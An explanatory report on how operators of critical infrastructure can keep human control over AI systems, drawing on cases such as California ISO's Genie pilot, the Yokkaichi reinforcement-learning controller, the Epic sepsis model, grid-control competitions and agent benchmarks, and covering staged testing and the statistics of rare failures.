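# Human control of AI in critical infrastructure: testing in context and monitoring in use

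## Where AI is used in critical infrastructure and what human control means

Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, transport, health care and communications, whose failure would endanger lives or disrupt society. Infrastructure operators are the organisations that run these systems, such as utilities and hospitals. They use office IT for bills, email and records, and operational technology (OT) to monitor and control physical equipment such as valves, circuit breakers and railway signals.

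Engineers have used statistical forecasts and rule-based automation in these services for many years. Machine learning software derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules that someone wrote out. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is spreading through American infrastructure faster than anyone is learning to safeguard it. They contrast a failed AI model at a bank, which may send a customer a needless fraud alert, with a failed AI-enabled control system at a utility, which may cut off power or water. AI failures at banks can be more serious than that, but the comparison shows why the same error rate can be tolerable in one place and alarming in another.

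### The layers of a control system

Engineers commonly describe the computer systems of a plant or grid with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. Measurements travel up through the levels and commands travel down. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies.

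| Level | What sits there | One use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valve motors, which touch the physical process | Sensor readings supply the training data for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate a single process automatically | A lightweight model inside the controller flags abnormal readings |
| 2: local supervisory systems | Screens and software through which staff watch and steer a process, such as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) | A model searches incoming data for early signs of failing equipment and alerts staff |
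| 3: site operations | Systems that serve the whole site, among them the historian, a database of past measurements | A model estimates from the historian's records when a machine will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems for running the company | A language model or AI agent speeds up work that passes between engineers and the business side |

At levels 0 to 3, the typical AI is a predictive model trained on specific measurements to give a specific kind of answer, such as a warning that a generator may fail within 30 days. General-purpose large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, typically appear at levels 4 and 5, where they may be used on data that the infrastructure operator has exported from its OT network.

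The difference between predictive models and language models matters for control. A predictive model usually returns a number or a category, and an engineer can set a range and have the plant ignore any output outside it. A language model returns free text, and its makers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. It can also make false statements that sound plausible.

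However, the division by level describes usual practice, and researchers are already working across it. Argonne National Laboratory has created GridMind, a system of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) that control-room staff can discuss grid problems with in plain language. In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi (2026) presented a tool that runs an AI model on local computers to handle SCADA alarms, which belong to level 2.

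### AI that advises and AI that acts

What an AI system's output can do matters more for human control than the system's level. Advisory AI, which CISA calls passive, gives a person a recommendation, and the person decides whether to act on it. Active AI changes equipment settings directly. Both kinds exist today.

The advisory example comes from the California Independent System Operator (California ISO), the infrastructure operator that balances the grid for 80% of the state, according to its software supplier, OATI. Owners of power lines and power stations must ask it before they take equipment out of service. The industry calls this an "outage", even when no customers lose power. Staff must process hundreds of outages a day, checking them against operating procedures, past cases and calculations of the effect on the grid. If they miss an error in a request, it can become a problem in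 real time.

In 2025 California ISO began a pilot of OATI's tool Genie, which uses large language models to help check outage requests. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes how several agents divide the work. One scans requests, including any free-form notes, for terms from California ISO's own dictionary and flags discrepancies. Others look up similar past outages or compile nightly summaries. Staff began testing four agents separately in July 2025, because a wrong answer is easier to trace in one small component than in a finished system. Genie also retrieves relevant documents before it answers and refers to them in the reply. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, reduces the risk of invented answers but does not remove it. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan of California ISO write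 that staff will keep the final decision and that Genie's suggestions will remain advisory.

OATI hoped to add the tool to the outage software by December 2025, while GovTech reported that this would happen early the following year. In *ISO 2025 Year in Review*, California ISO's chief executive, Mainzer (2025), was still calling it a pilot at the end of the year. California ISO also contributed to a 2026 conference panel on what control rooms actually run, the subject of OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, so the collaboration has evidently continued, but this does not show full adoption. California ISO's first measure of success was the time staff spend reviewing outages. This is a sensible measure, but reviews could get shorter because Genie finds the right page sooner or because people read less carefully, and timing them would not show which.

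An example of active control is a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The plant counts as critical infrastructure only under a broad definition, but it uses the same sort of valves, controllers and alarms as a water works or a power station. Staff at one distillation tower had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible, a task that conventional automation had never fully managed.

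ENEOS Materials and the control-equipment maker Yokogawa gave the job to a reinforcement-learning model, a program that tries actions, receives a score for the results and learns to favour the actions that score well. It is a special-purpose controller, not a language model. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes the steps. The team built a simulator from plant data and trained the model there, so that its early mistakes could not affect the plant. Engineers then examined its behaviour and trained it further if they could not explain what it did or saw no clear energy saving. For the next six months the model only recommended settings, which staff reviewed and entered by hand if they agreed. After that it controlled the valves directly, within fixed limits. The plant's existing alarms and interlocks (automatic devices that block dangerous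 states) stayed active, and staff could switch the AI off and return to conventional control.

The trial that Yokogawa (2022) announced as a world first ran for 35 days (840 hours) in January and February 2022 without a manual takeover or a substandard product. At the previous rate, staff would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments over that period. Yokogawa (2023) announced formal adoption in March 2023, after almost another year of operation. By 2026 the model had been in use for more than four years, which must include the original trial. ENEOS Materials reported that steam use was about 40% lower than under manual control.

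These are good results, but they come from the two companies with the most to gain from them. Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's coverage, which draws on a talk at Yokogawa's user conference. The results cover only one tower and two valves, while a grid has thousands of connected parts, so four good years at Yokkaichi are weak evidence of how an AI would behave on a grid.

### Control, oversight and the place of the person

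*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, two terms often used interchangeably, by when each happens and what it does. Control acts directly on the system, before or during operation, to prevent failure. Oversight either reviews what the system has done or works through management and policy; it detects failures, repairs their effects and gives people an incentive to prevent more. At Yokkaichi, the fixed limits and the ability to switch the AI off are means of control, while a monthly review of the model's past decisions would be oversight.

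Control and oversight are not always easy to tell apart. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. The inspector is part of the system's control if the line and the inspector form one system, but oversees it from outside if the line is a system by itself. Management has to decide which description applies and write it down, because otherwise nobody can judge whether the arrangement works.

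Oversight can prevent harm only if people also have some means of control. An alarm about a dangerous setting is of little use if staff cannot change the setting. Control needs either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge in real time what to allow. A fuel injector pump works far too quickly for human judgement, so engineers define its limits completely and leave people out of real-time control. They can do this because they know the system and everything it may encounter. Where the context changes or the scope of action is open, they cannot define every limit in advance, and a person has to judge the cases that the limits do not cover.

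A human is "in the loop" when the AI's action takes effect only after a person approves it, and "on the loop" when the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The Yokkaichi model ran with a human in the loop for six months before it moved to having a human on the loop. Genie has a human in the loop because its suggestions do nothing until somebody uses them.

Manheim and Homewood doubt, with good reason, that having a human in the loop is always safer. In some systems, the procedure requires a person's approval, but the designers neither expect anyone to refuse it nor help them to do so. The approval step then makes an automatic process look as if it involves human judgement. A human on the loop may not understand what is happening until after the AI has acted. Either arrangement can therefore lead to a loss of human control, in which the responsible people can no longer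 see, correct or stop what the AI does in time to prevent harm, even if they are nominally in charge.

### Who the parties are

Several parties share responsibility for an AI system in infrastructure. The model developer trains the model. The product vendor builds it into a product for infrastructure operators. The infrastructure operator installs the product and is accountable for the service. The supervisor is the person who watches the AI system during operation and has the authority to correct or stop it. (Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" more broadly, to cover both control and oversight.) The regulator sets requirements and checks whether infrastructure operators meet them.

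One company may fill two of these roles. Yokogawa developed its algorithm jointly with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology and also sells the product; OATI adapted Genie's language models to California ISO's records and runs them in its own data centres. In other cases more organisations are involved, and knowledge gets lost between them. The developer may never have seen the control room, and the supervisor who works there may have little idea what data the model was trained on. Infrastructure operators may also acquire AI without deliberately choosing it. Some OT devices now come with AI built in, so CISA urges buyers to make vendors disclose it.

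Regulators are still finding out some of the ways AI is used in critical infrastructure. Walton (2026) reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* that on 17 September 2026 the state's regulators launched an audit of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI.

### An invented control room

A small example with invented figures shows how these pieces depend on each other. An AI assistant in an electric utility's control room makes 50 switching recommendations a day, proposing which circuit breakers to open or close so that power takes another route or a crew can repair a line. One percent of the recommendations are unsafe. For example, one might restore power to a line while people are working on it. A human supervisor reviews every recommendation before any breaker opens or closes, and catches 90% of the unsafe ones.

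The assistant thus makes 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 unsafe recommendations a day, or one every two days. The supervisor misses a tenth of them, which leaves 0.05 a day, or one unsafe switching action every 20 days (about 18 a year). This is dangerous for people working on the lines, even though the utility has a human in the loop and both percentages sound respectable.

The calculation also depends on several assumptions. The 1% must come from a measurement, and a figure from the vendor's laboratory may not hold in a control room with its own data, screens and staff. Why must an infrastructure operator test an AI system inside the service that uses it, and how can the operator do that safely? Both percentages may change later. The 1% may change through drift, which is a change over time in the inputs, the process or the AI system that makes earlier test results unreliable. The supervisor may also grow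 tired or too trusting, which would change the 90%. How can the utility detect drift, or a loss of human control, before somebody gets hurt? The 90% also depends on the supervisor having time to think. In a storm, with lines failing one after another, a delay may be as dangerous as a wrong approval. How can people stay in charge when they have only minutes or seconds to act?

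## Why a model has to be tested inside the system that uses it

A developer testing a model by itself chooses the inputs, decides which tools the model can use and what it may change, and scores the answers directly. The score doesn't depend on how a screen displays the answers or how tired a supervisor is. These controlled conditions make the test repeatable and let buyers compare models. The infrastructure operator then installs the model with different inputs, tools and permissions, and with its own screens and staff. Any of these differences can change the risk, even if the model is the same.

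In the invented control room, for example, the vendor may have tested the assistant on tidy records, while the utility's own records contain abbreviations, late entries and work permits that nobody has closed. The assistant may consult a program that calculates power flows, and if that program's map of the grid is a week out of date, even a sound model will give unsafe advice. When the assistant is wrong, its permissions determine whether it only gives bad advice or also operates a circuit breaker. A supervisor whose screen shows the recommendation next to a list of crews at work is more likely to spot a conflict than one whose screen shows only an "approve" button. The supervisor may also have either ten minutes or only twenty seconds to review each recommendation.

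Context-specific testing means testing the whole system as installed, with its data, tools, permissions, interface and staff. At a June 2024 workshop, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind said a review of AI evaluations had found that most examined the model in isolation (National Academies, *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management*, 2025). Weidinger recommended the approach of aerospace engineers, who assess the safety of a whole system, including its people.

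### The rate of harmful actions

A simple formula separates what a test of the model can measure from what it cannot:

*harmful actions per day = decisions per day × share unsafe × share not caught*

"Harmful" here means that an unsafe action takes effect, even if nobody is injured. The table applies the formula to the invented control room, where 1% of the 50 daily recommendations are unsafe.

| Review (all figures invented) | Calculation | Unsafe actions that take effect |
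|---|---|---|
| Supervisor catches 90% | 50 × 0.01 × 0.10 | 0.05 a day, or one in 20 days |
| Supervisor catches 70% | 50 × 0.01 × 0.30 | 0.15 a day, or about one a week |
| No review | 50 × 0.01 × 1 | 0.5 a day, or one in 2 days |

The model is the same in all three rows, but the rate varies by a factor of ten. If the share of errors caught falls from 90% to 70%, three times as many get through (30% instead of 10%).

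A test of the model alone can measure only the share of its outputs that are unsafe, and the result applies to the utility only if the test inputs resemble the utility's own. Such a test also cannot show how the factors affect each other. Suppose a new version of the assistant halved the unsafe share to 0.5%, but the supervisor, reassured by the improvement, began to catch only 70% of the errors. The rate of uncaught errors would be 50 × 0.005 × 0.30 = 0.075 a day, up from 0.05. The errors that remain in a better model may also be subtler. If the utility measured its supervisor's 90% catch rate by planting obvious mistakes, that figure may not hold for the mistakes the assistant makes.

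### Why a good alarm can usually be wrong

Many AI systems in infrastructure raise alarms, and the value of an alarm depends on how common the problem is. Engineers describe an alarm by its sensitivity, the share of faults that set it off, and its specificity, the share of fault-free periods in which it stays silent. The share of alarms that are right also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all periods that contain a fault:

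*share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]*

A hypothetical alarm with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity monitors 10,000 periods. If one period in 10 has a fault, the alarm catches 900 of the 1,000 faults. It also goes off in 5% of the 9,000 healthy periods, which adds 450 false alarms, so 67% of its 1,350 alarms are correct. If only one period in 1,000 has a fault, the alarm catches 9 of the 10 faults and raises about 500 false alarms in the 9,990 healthy periods, so only 1.8% of its alarms are correct.

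The alarm is the same in both cases. A vendor needs plenty of faults in its test data to measure sensitivity, so a test set with one fault in ten would be a natural choice. Faults are much rarer on a well-run grid. Staff who bought the alarm because of the vendor's test would find that 98 out of 100 alarms were false, and they would soon stop hurrying to check them.

### The Epic sepsis model

Many hospitals learned this from a model that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are ambiguous. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

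*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an independent test by researchers at the University of Michigan. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes, and the researchers compared these scores with whether the patient developed sepsis, which happened in 2,552 stays (7%).

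Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have needed to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model did identify 183 patients with sepsis (7% of the cases) who had not received antibiotics in time.

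Much of the gap came from what each side counted as success. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model thus learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a more clinical definition and removed scores from patients whom the model had flagged only after a clinician acted. Singh criticised Epic for using a definition that meant little to a hospital or its patients, but did not accuse it of faulty analysis.

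The model's performance also depended on the hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, it did worse in hospitals that had more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests, which is from slightly worse than chance to as good as Epic had promised. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 encounters in two county emergency departments. The model's specificity there was 95.3%, almost the same as the invented alarm's, and only 7.6% of its alerts were right.

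For the second version, released in 2022, Epic replaced the original statistical formula with many small decision trees, trained the model on a clinical definition of sepsis, and let each hospital retrain it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. The figures in the last two columns of the table apply if each health system sets its alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

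| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version performed better than the first at every site, and this time the outside results roughly matched or exceeded Epic's own figures (0.83 to 0.86). But hospitals still could not have copied each other's settings. Emory's threshold would have missed many more cases at Michigan, and Michigan's would have produced far too many alerts at Emory. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

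Staff working habits also affected how useful the model was. The model needs a blood count to make reliable predictions in the first hour. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients became ill within that hour without having had a blood count, so the model was no help to them. The results may overstate the model's performance, because staff saw its alerts during the study and may have responded by ordering the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. The study did not examine whether the alerts saved lives.

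Mass General Brigham avoided that problem by running the second version silently before deciding whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, analysed 198,494 encounters in which the model made predictions that no clinician saw. The model's AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they applied. With one of these definitions and a time horizon of eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department but 0.76 in intensive care, so a hospital relying on the overall figure would overestimate how well the model performs in its intensive care unit.

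### Language models in real workflows

The sepsis model returns a number. With a language model, the user also has to ask for help, understand the reply and decide what to do with it, so a test of the model alone can miss more.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to three language models and then to 1,298 members of the British public, some of whom could consult one of the models. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, they did so in only 66–73%, often because people left out important symptoms. These participants then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, and did worse than people who used internet searches or their own knowledge. The models did better with simulated participants, so a test that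 used only simulated participants would have missed much of the problem.

Those participants had no medical training, and newer models outperform the ones in the study. Control room supervisors know their work and would probably ask better questions, but studies of health workers suggest that professional knowledge does not eliminate the gap.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in Nigeria in which health workers drafted a care plan for each of 660 patient visits, then revised it after reading a language model's comments. For safety, a physician then saw each patient separately and gave the actual treatment. The workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions in more than half of the cases. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the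 patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests gave mixed results. Workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations but hardly filtered them, doing only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

Penda Health built a language model into the patient records at its clinics in Kenya. The model, which Michigan Public (2026) identifies as GPT-4o, checked clinicians' notes and raised a red alert if something looked wrong. An early study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool, but only when Penda fitted it to the way clinicians worked and encouraged them to use it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Clinicians with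 the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans. Treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. After adjustment, the estimate favoured the tool, so a modest benefit is still possible.

Experts in the Kenyan trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged 92% of the advice to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but clinicians followed it fully in only 195 cases. The experts considered 716 of the clinicians' decisions unjustified, and most of these must have involved sound advice that the clinicians ignored or only partly followed. A test of the model alone could not have shown that staff in Kenya did not fully follow much of the good advice, or that staff in the other country accepted bad advice almost as readily as good.

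A utility could easily repeat the mistake of judging an assistant only by its written recommendations. If senior engineers grade them, the utility will learn whether the recommendations read well, but it also needs to know which breakers its staff open and close as a result.

### Objections to local testing

Small utilities may be unable to afford any of this. Mass General Brigham retrained its sepsis model on about 250,000 encounters, and a rural water works has neither the records nor the analysts to do anything similar. At the National Academies workshop, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University called cost a significant barrier to evaluation. The Internet Security Alliance (2026) proposes certifying AI systems before they enter critical infrastructure, arguing that this is cheaper than having regulators continuously approve every deployment. Certification is probably cheaper, and it could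 cover properties that are the same everywhere, such as resistance to known attacks, but it could not have determined which alert threshold the four health systems should use.

More of the testing can be shared. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) already tests language models on questions written and reviewed by power industry experts, and publishes the results in *The Power Sector’s AI Benchmarking Hub*. EPRI (2026) reports that leading models scored about 83–86% on multiple-choice questions, but that accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points when they had to write their own answers. On expert-level questions, the top models scored only 46–71%. The 2025 tests covered GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to E&E News' *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge*, so the scores are already dated. They still show that the format of a test can change the result, even before a model is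 installed. EPRI plans to run pilots in utilities' daily work next.

Pooling also helps with rare errors. In 30 days the invented assistant would make 1,500 recommendations, of which about 15 would be unsafe. A supervisor who catches 90% would stop 13 or 14 of them, and one who catches 70% would stop 10 or 11. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. Ten utilities with the same product and similar control rooms would see about 150 unsafe recommendations a month, enough to tell the two catch rates apart on average, but not to judge any one utility's staff. Each utility would still have to try the system with its own data and people, in stages, starting with one that has no effect on equipment. If it cannot do that, it should not give the AI permission to act.

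Developers already test their models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks. Infrastructure operators need those tests and could not do them as well themselves. But an assistant with no dangerous abilities could still restore power to a line where people are working if it relied on an out-of-date work permit. Good general scores also don't guarantee good results in a particular setting. Bean and colleagues compared the models' scores on medical exam questions with how they did in conversations on the same topics, and found almost no correlation.

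Vendors may also refuse to disclose how their products work. According to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), the Michigan researchers complained that Epic kept its performance documents confidential and had not put them through peer review. The researchers could still test the model because they had its scores and knew which patients had developed sepsis, but secrecy makes it harder to understand a failure or predict the next one. Dutta and colleagues report that customers can now read full details of how Epic developed the second version.

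A small utility has little power to demand the same from its vendor, but a common set of requirements would help. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing to help infrastructure operators pass their requirements to developers and others in the supply chain. It also mentions AI bills of materials, which list the components of an AI system. The guidance was only a concept note in April 2026, so it does not yet require anyone to disclose anything.

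### Who should test what

At Mass General Brigham, Epic chose the type of model, its inputs and its training settings. The hospital group matched those inputs to its own records, trained the model on its own patients and tested it on later patients. A similar division of work would suit other infrastructure, with each party testing what it is best placed to see and passing on the evidence.

| Party | What it tests | What it passes on |
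|---|---|---|
| Model developer | General abilities, including dangerous ones, and typical errors | Results, known weaknesses and notice of any change to the model |
| Product vendor | The product with its tools, on data from several sites | Required inputs, a list of components and the conditions under which the results held |
| Shared test facility | Rare faults and attacks that one site would seldom see | Results that every member can use |
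| Infrastructure operator | The installed system, with local data, permissions, screens and staff | Local error rates and incidents, reported back to the vendor |

Vendors and operators have to share evidence with each other. Operators have to report supervisors' near misses so that the vendor can warn other utilities. Vendors have to tell operators about model updates, because otherwise operators will keep relying on tests of software they no longer run.

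## Testing in stages before deployment

An infrastructure operator can first test an AI system on old records, where its mistakes cannot hurt anyone, and then give it more influence over the service in small steps. Each stage should end with a gate, a result the system must achieve before it moves on. The operator should write the gates down before testing starts, because people are tempted to explain away a disappointing result after a year of work and expense.

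The table shows how the utility with the invented control room might arrange six stages.

| Stage | What goes in | What the utility measures | Result that permits the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Past grid data, alarms and work permits | Share of recommendations that engineers judge unsafe | Unsafe share below a preset limit, and a known cause for each unsafe case |
| Simulation | Artificial days, including storms and equipment faults | Overloads and power cuts, compared with existing methods | At least as safe as existing methods in every type of emergency, not only on average |
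| Hardware-in-the-loop | Commands sent through real controllers to a simulated grid | Delays, lost messages and responses to forbidden commands | Controllers block every forbidden command |
| Shadow mode | Live data, with outputs that nobody uses | Unsafe share, and disagreements with staff | Unsafe share still below the limit after a preset number of recommendations |
| Advice with approval | Live data, with a supervisor who approves or rejects | Errors caught, review times and near misses | Catch rate and review times within limits on busy shifts as well as quiet ones |
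| Limited action | Live data, with a few devices under the AI's direct control | Manual takeovers, breaches of limits and near misses | A preset period without serious trouble, after which the utility relaxes one limit |

### From old records to live equipment

In a replay, engineers feed the assistant past data as if it were arriving live. They have to hide whatever staff did not know at the time. If a clerk entered a work permit an hour late, the assistant must also receive it an hour late, or the test will overstate the assistant's performance. Replay is cheap and uses the utility's own untidy records, but those records cannot show what would have happened if staff had taken a different action that the assistant recommends. A simulator can calculate the effect of any action, but its results are only as accurate as its model of the grid.

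Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real controllers to a simulated process. A computer calculates the voltages and currents of a simulated grid and sends them to the controllers as electrical signals. The controllers react as they would on the real grid, and the computer works out the effect. This can expose problems that a pure simulation leaves out, such as a command that arrives two seconds late or a controller that restarts halfway through a job. CISA places this testing after quicker, cruder tests and before any test on the live system. It cannot reveal errors in the simulation itself, and it does not test the staff.

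In shadow mode, the AI runs on live data while the utility records its outputs but does not use them, as Mass General Brigham did with its sepsis model. The assistant must now handle missing readings and late entries as they occur. As with replay, engineers still have to judge or simulate what would have happened if staff had followed a different recommendation. Shadow mode also can't show how staff would treat the advice.

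Advice with approval is the first stage that tests supervisors in their real work, and the first that can hurt somebody. In the invented control room, one unsafe switching action would get through every 20 days. The utility needs to find this out before the stage begins, by testing supervisors on a simulator.

In the last stage the AI acts by itself within operating limits, the range of states and actions that the utility allows it. The limits might confine it to one substation, in fair weather, and to switching that staff can reverse within minutes. The reinforcement-learning model at Yokkaichi began similarly, with two valves and fixed limits. Good results inside the limits are weak evidence of what would happen outside them, so the utility should widen them one at a time. After a run of errors, the utility should return the AI to an earlier stage, and it should start any new version of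 the model again with replay.

### Grid simulators and the power network competitions

Grid companies could not let a reinforcement-learning program practise on real power lines. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that the French transmission company RTE therefore developed Grid2Op, open-source software in which AI agents can practise on simulated grids. RTE also started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, first held in 2019.

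In the competitions, each step in Grid2Op represents five minutes. The agent receives the flow on every line and the supply and demand at every point on the grid. It can change how lines connect inside a substation, which costs little, or change the output of power stations, which costs more. A power-flow program then calculates the new flows. If a line stays overloaded for too long, it disconnects and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload. The run ends as soon as any customers lose power.

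*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 competition, which tested agents on 24 hidden weeks in each of two tracks. In the "robustness" track, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the "adaptability" track, agents faced mixes of renewable and conventional power that they had not seen in training. An agent scored 80 points for completing a week, 0 for lasting as long as one that did nothing, and −100 for an immediate blackout. No agent earned the additional 20 points available for cutting costs.

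A team from the technology company Baidu, which had no background in power systems, won both tracks with average scores of 59.26 and 51.06. But every agent failed to complete the same 9 of the 24 weeks in the robustness track, almost all of them in winter, when demand was high. In the adaptability track, the 7 weeks that no agent completed all had high shares of renewable power. The averages hide these shared failures, which matter for safety because they occurred in the conditions in which control room staff would most want help.

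The competition also showed the value of using hidden test data and comparing systems with simpler ones. One team scored 10 points lower on the final test than on the data for which it had received feedback. The runner-up in the adaptability track scored 49.32, less than two points behind Baidu, with a simple program that tried out actions from a list of 200. A utility that tested only the more complicated system would not find out how little the added complexity improved the score.

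Some researchers still use very small grids. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) reports experiments on the 14-substation network from the first competition, with 1,004 scenarios. The researchers kept back a tenth of these for testing. *RL2Grid* (2025) presents a larger set of tasks designed with transmission companies, and describes more realistic simulators as necessary before deployment.

### Benchmarks of language-model agents

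Language models can produce a convincing engineering report that contains a dangerous mistake, so newer benchmarks check the physics rather than the writing. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) presents 41 types of task in eight areas, from setting protective relays to restoring power after a fault. The agent returns its answer in a fixed format. A program then recalculates the relevant quantities and lists any violations, and the agent's explanation does not affect its score.

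The strongest agents came close to the maximum score, while a smaller open model did worse. But the tasks are compact and none of the checks yet uses a full grid simulator, so a high score does not show that an agent could help run a real grid. Trashchenkov also found a bug in the scoring software by looking at tasks that every agent failed. Utilities could do the same, because a test that every agent fails may itself be wrong.

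*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find dangerous combinations of failures in a power grid. The grid has 46 lines and transformers, so there are 1,035 ways to lose two at once. An agent may run an exact check on only 80 of these pairs and then reports the 20 it considers worst. Software hidden from the agent has already ranked all 1,035. The researchers pay special attention to "false-safe" conclusions, in which an agent treats a dangerous case as safe without evidence.

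The false-safe rate measures the right error and can help to compare agents, but it does not estimate how often one would wrongly call a real grid safe. The benchmark counts 52 pairs as dangerous but lets an agent report only 20, so even a perfect agent would leave out 32 and have a false-safe rate of 62%. The calculations also ignore voltage problems.

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) let agents respond to 20 fault scenarios in a simulated chemical plant. Without an agent, 18 of the faults stopped the plant. When software checked their proposed actions first, three of the four language models cut this to 5–8 stops and recovered $209,000–265,000 of an estimated $399,000 loss.

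The type of check mattered for the fourth model, Llama 3.2 3B. It had 13 stops with no check, 7 when fixed rules decided which actions to allow, and 15 when another language model acted as judge. With 20 scenarios, the difference between 13 and 15 could easily be chance, but the result gives no reason to trust a second language model as a safety barrier.

In four scenarios, all involving a loss of cooling, the researchers found no single action that would have saved the plant. A gate that required no stops would therefore have been unreasonable, and the best result of 5 may be close to the limit for agents that can make only one change. In some tests, a second simulation predicted the effect of each action before the agent took it. That simulation matched the simulated plant exactly, an advantage agents would not have in a real plant. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model advice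 in industry, accordingly lists validated plant models, site-specific safety review and staff training among the conditions for any deployment.

### How many trials are enough

A test without failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To support a failure rate below *p* with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

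*n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)*

"ln" is the natural logarithm. "95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of *p* or worse would pass such a test by luck at most 5% of the time. The last column of the table is based on the invented control room's 50 recommendations a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 6 days |
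| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 60 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 20 months |

By this rule, even an agent that completed all 24 weeks of a Learning to Run a Power Network track would have shown only that it fails in fewer than about 12% of such weeks.

The test is also hard to pass. If a utility requires a failure rate below 0.1% and the assistant's true rate is 0.01%, the assistant still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. The utility can allow for one failure by planning a longer test from the start (473 trials instead of 299 for the 1% limit), but it can't run 299 trials, see a failure and then extend the test until the assistant passes.

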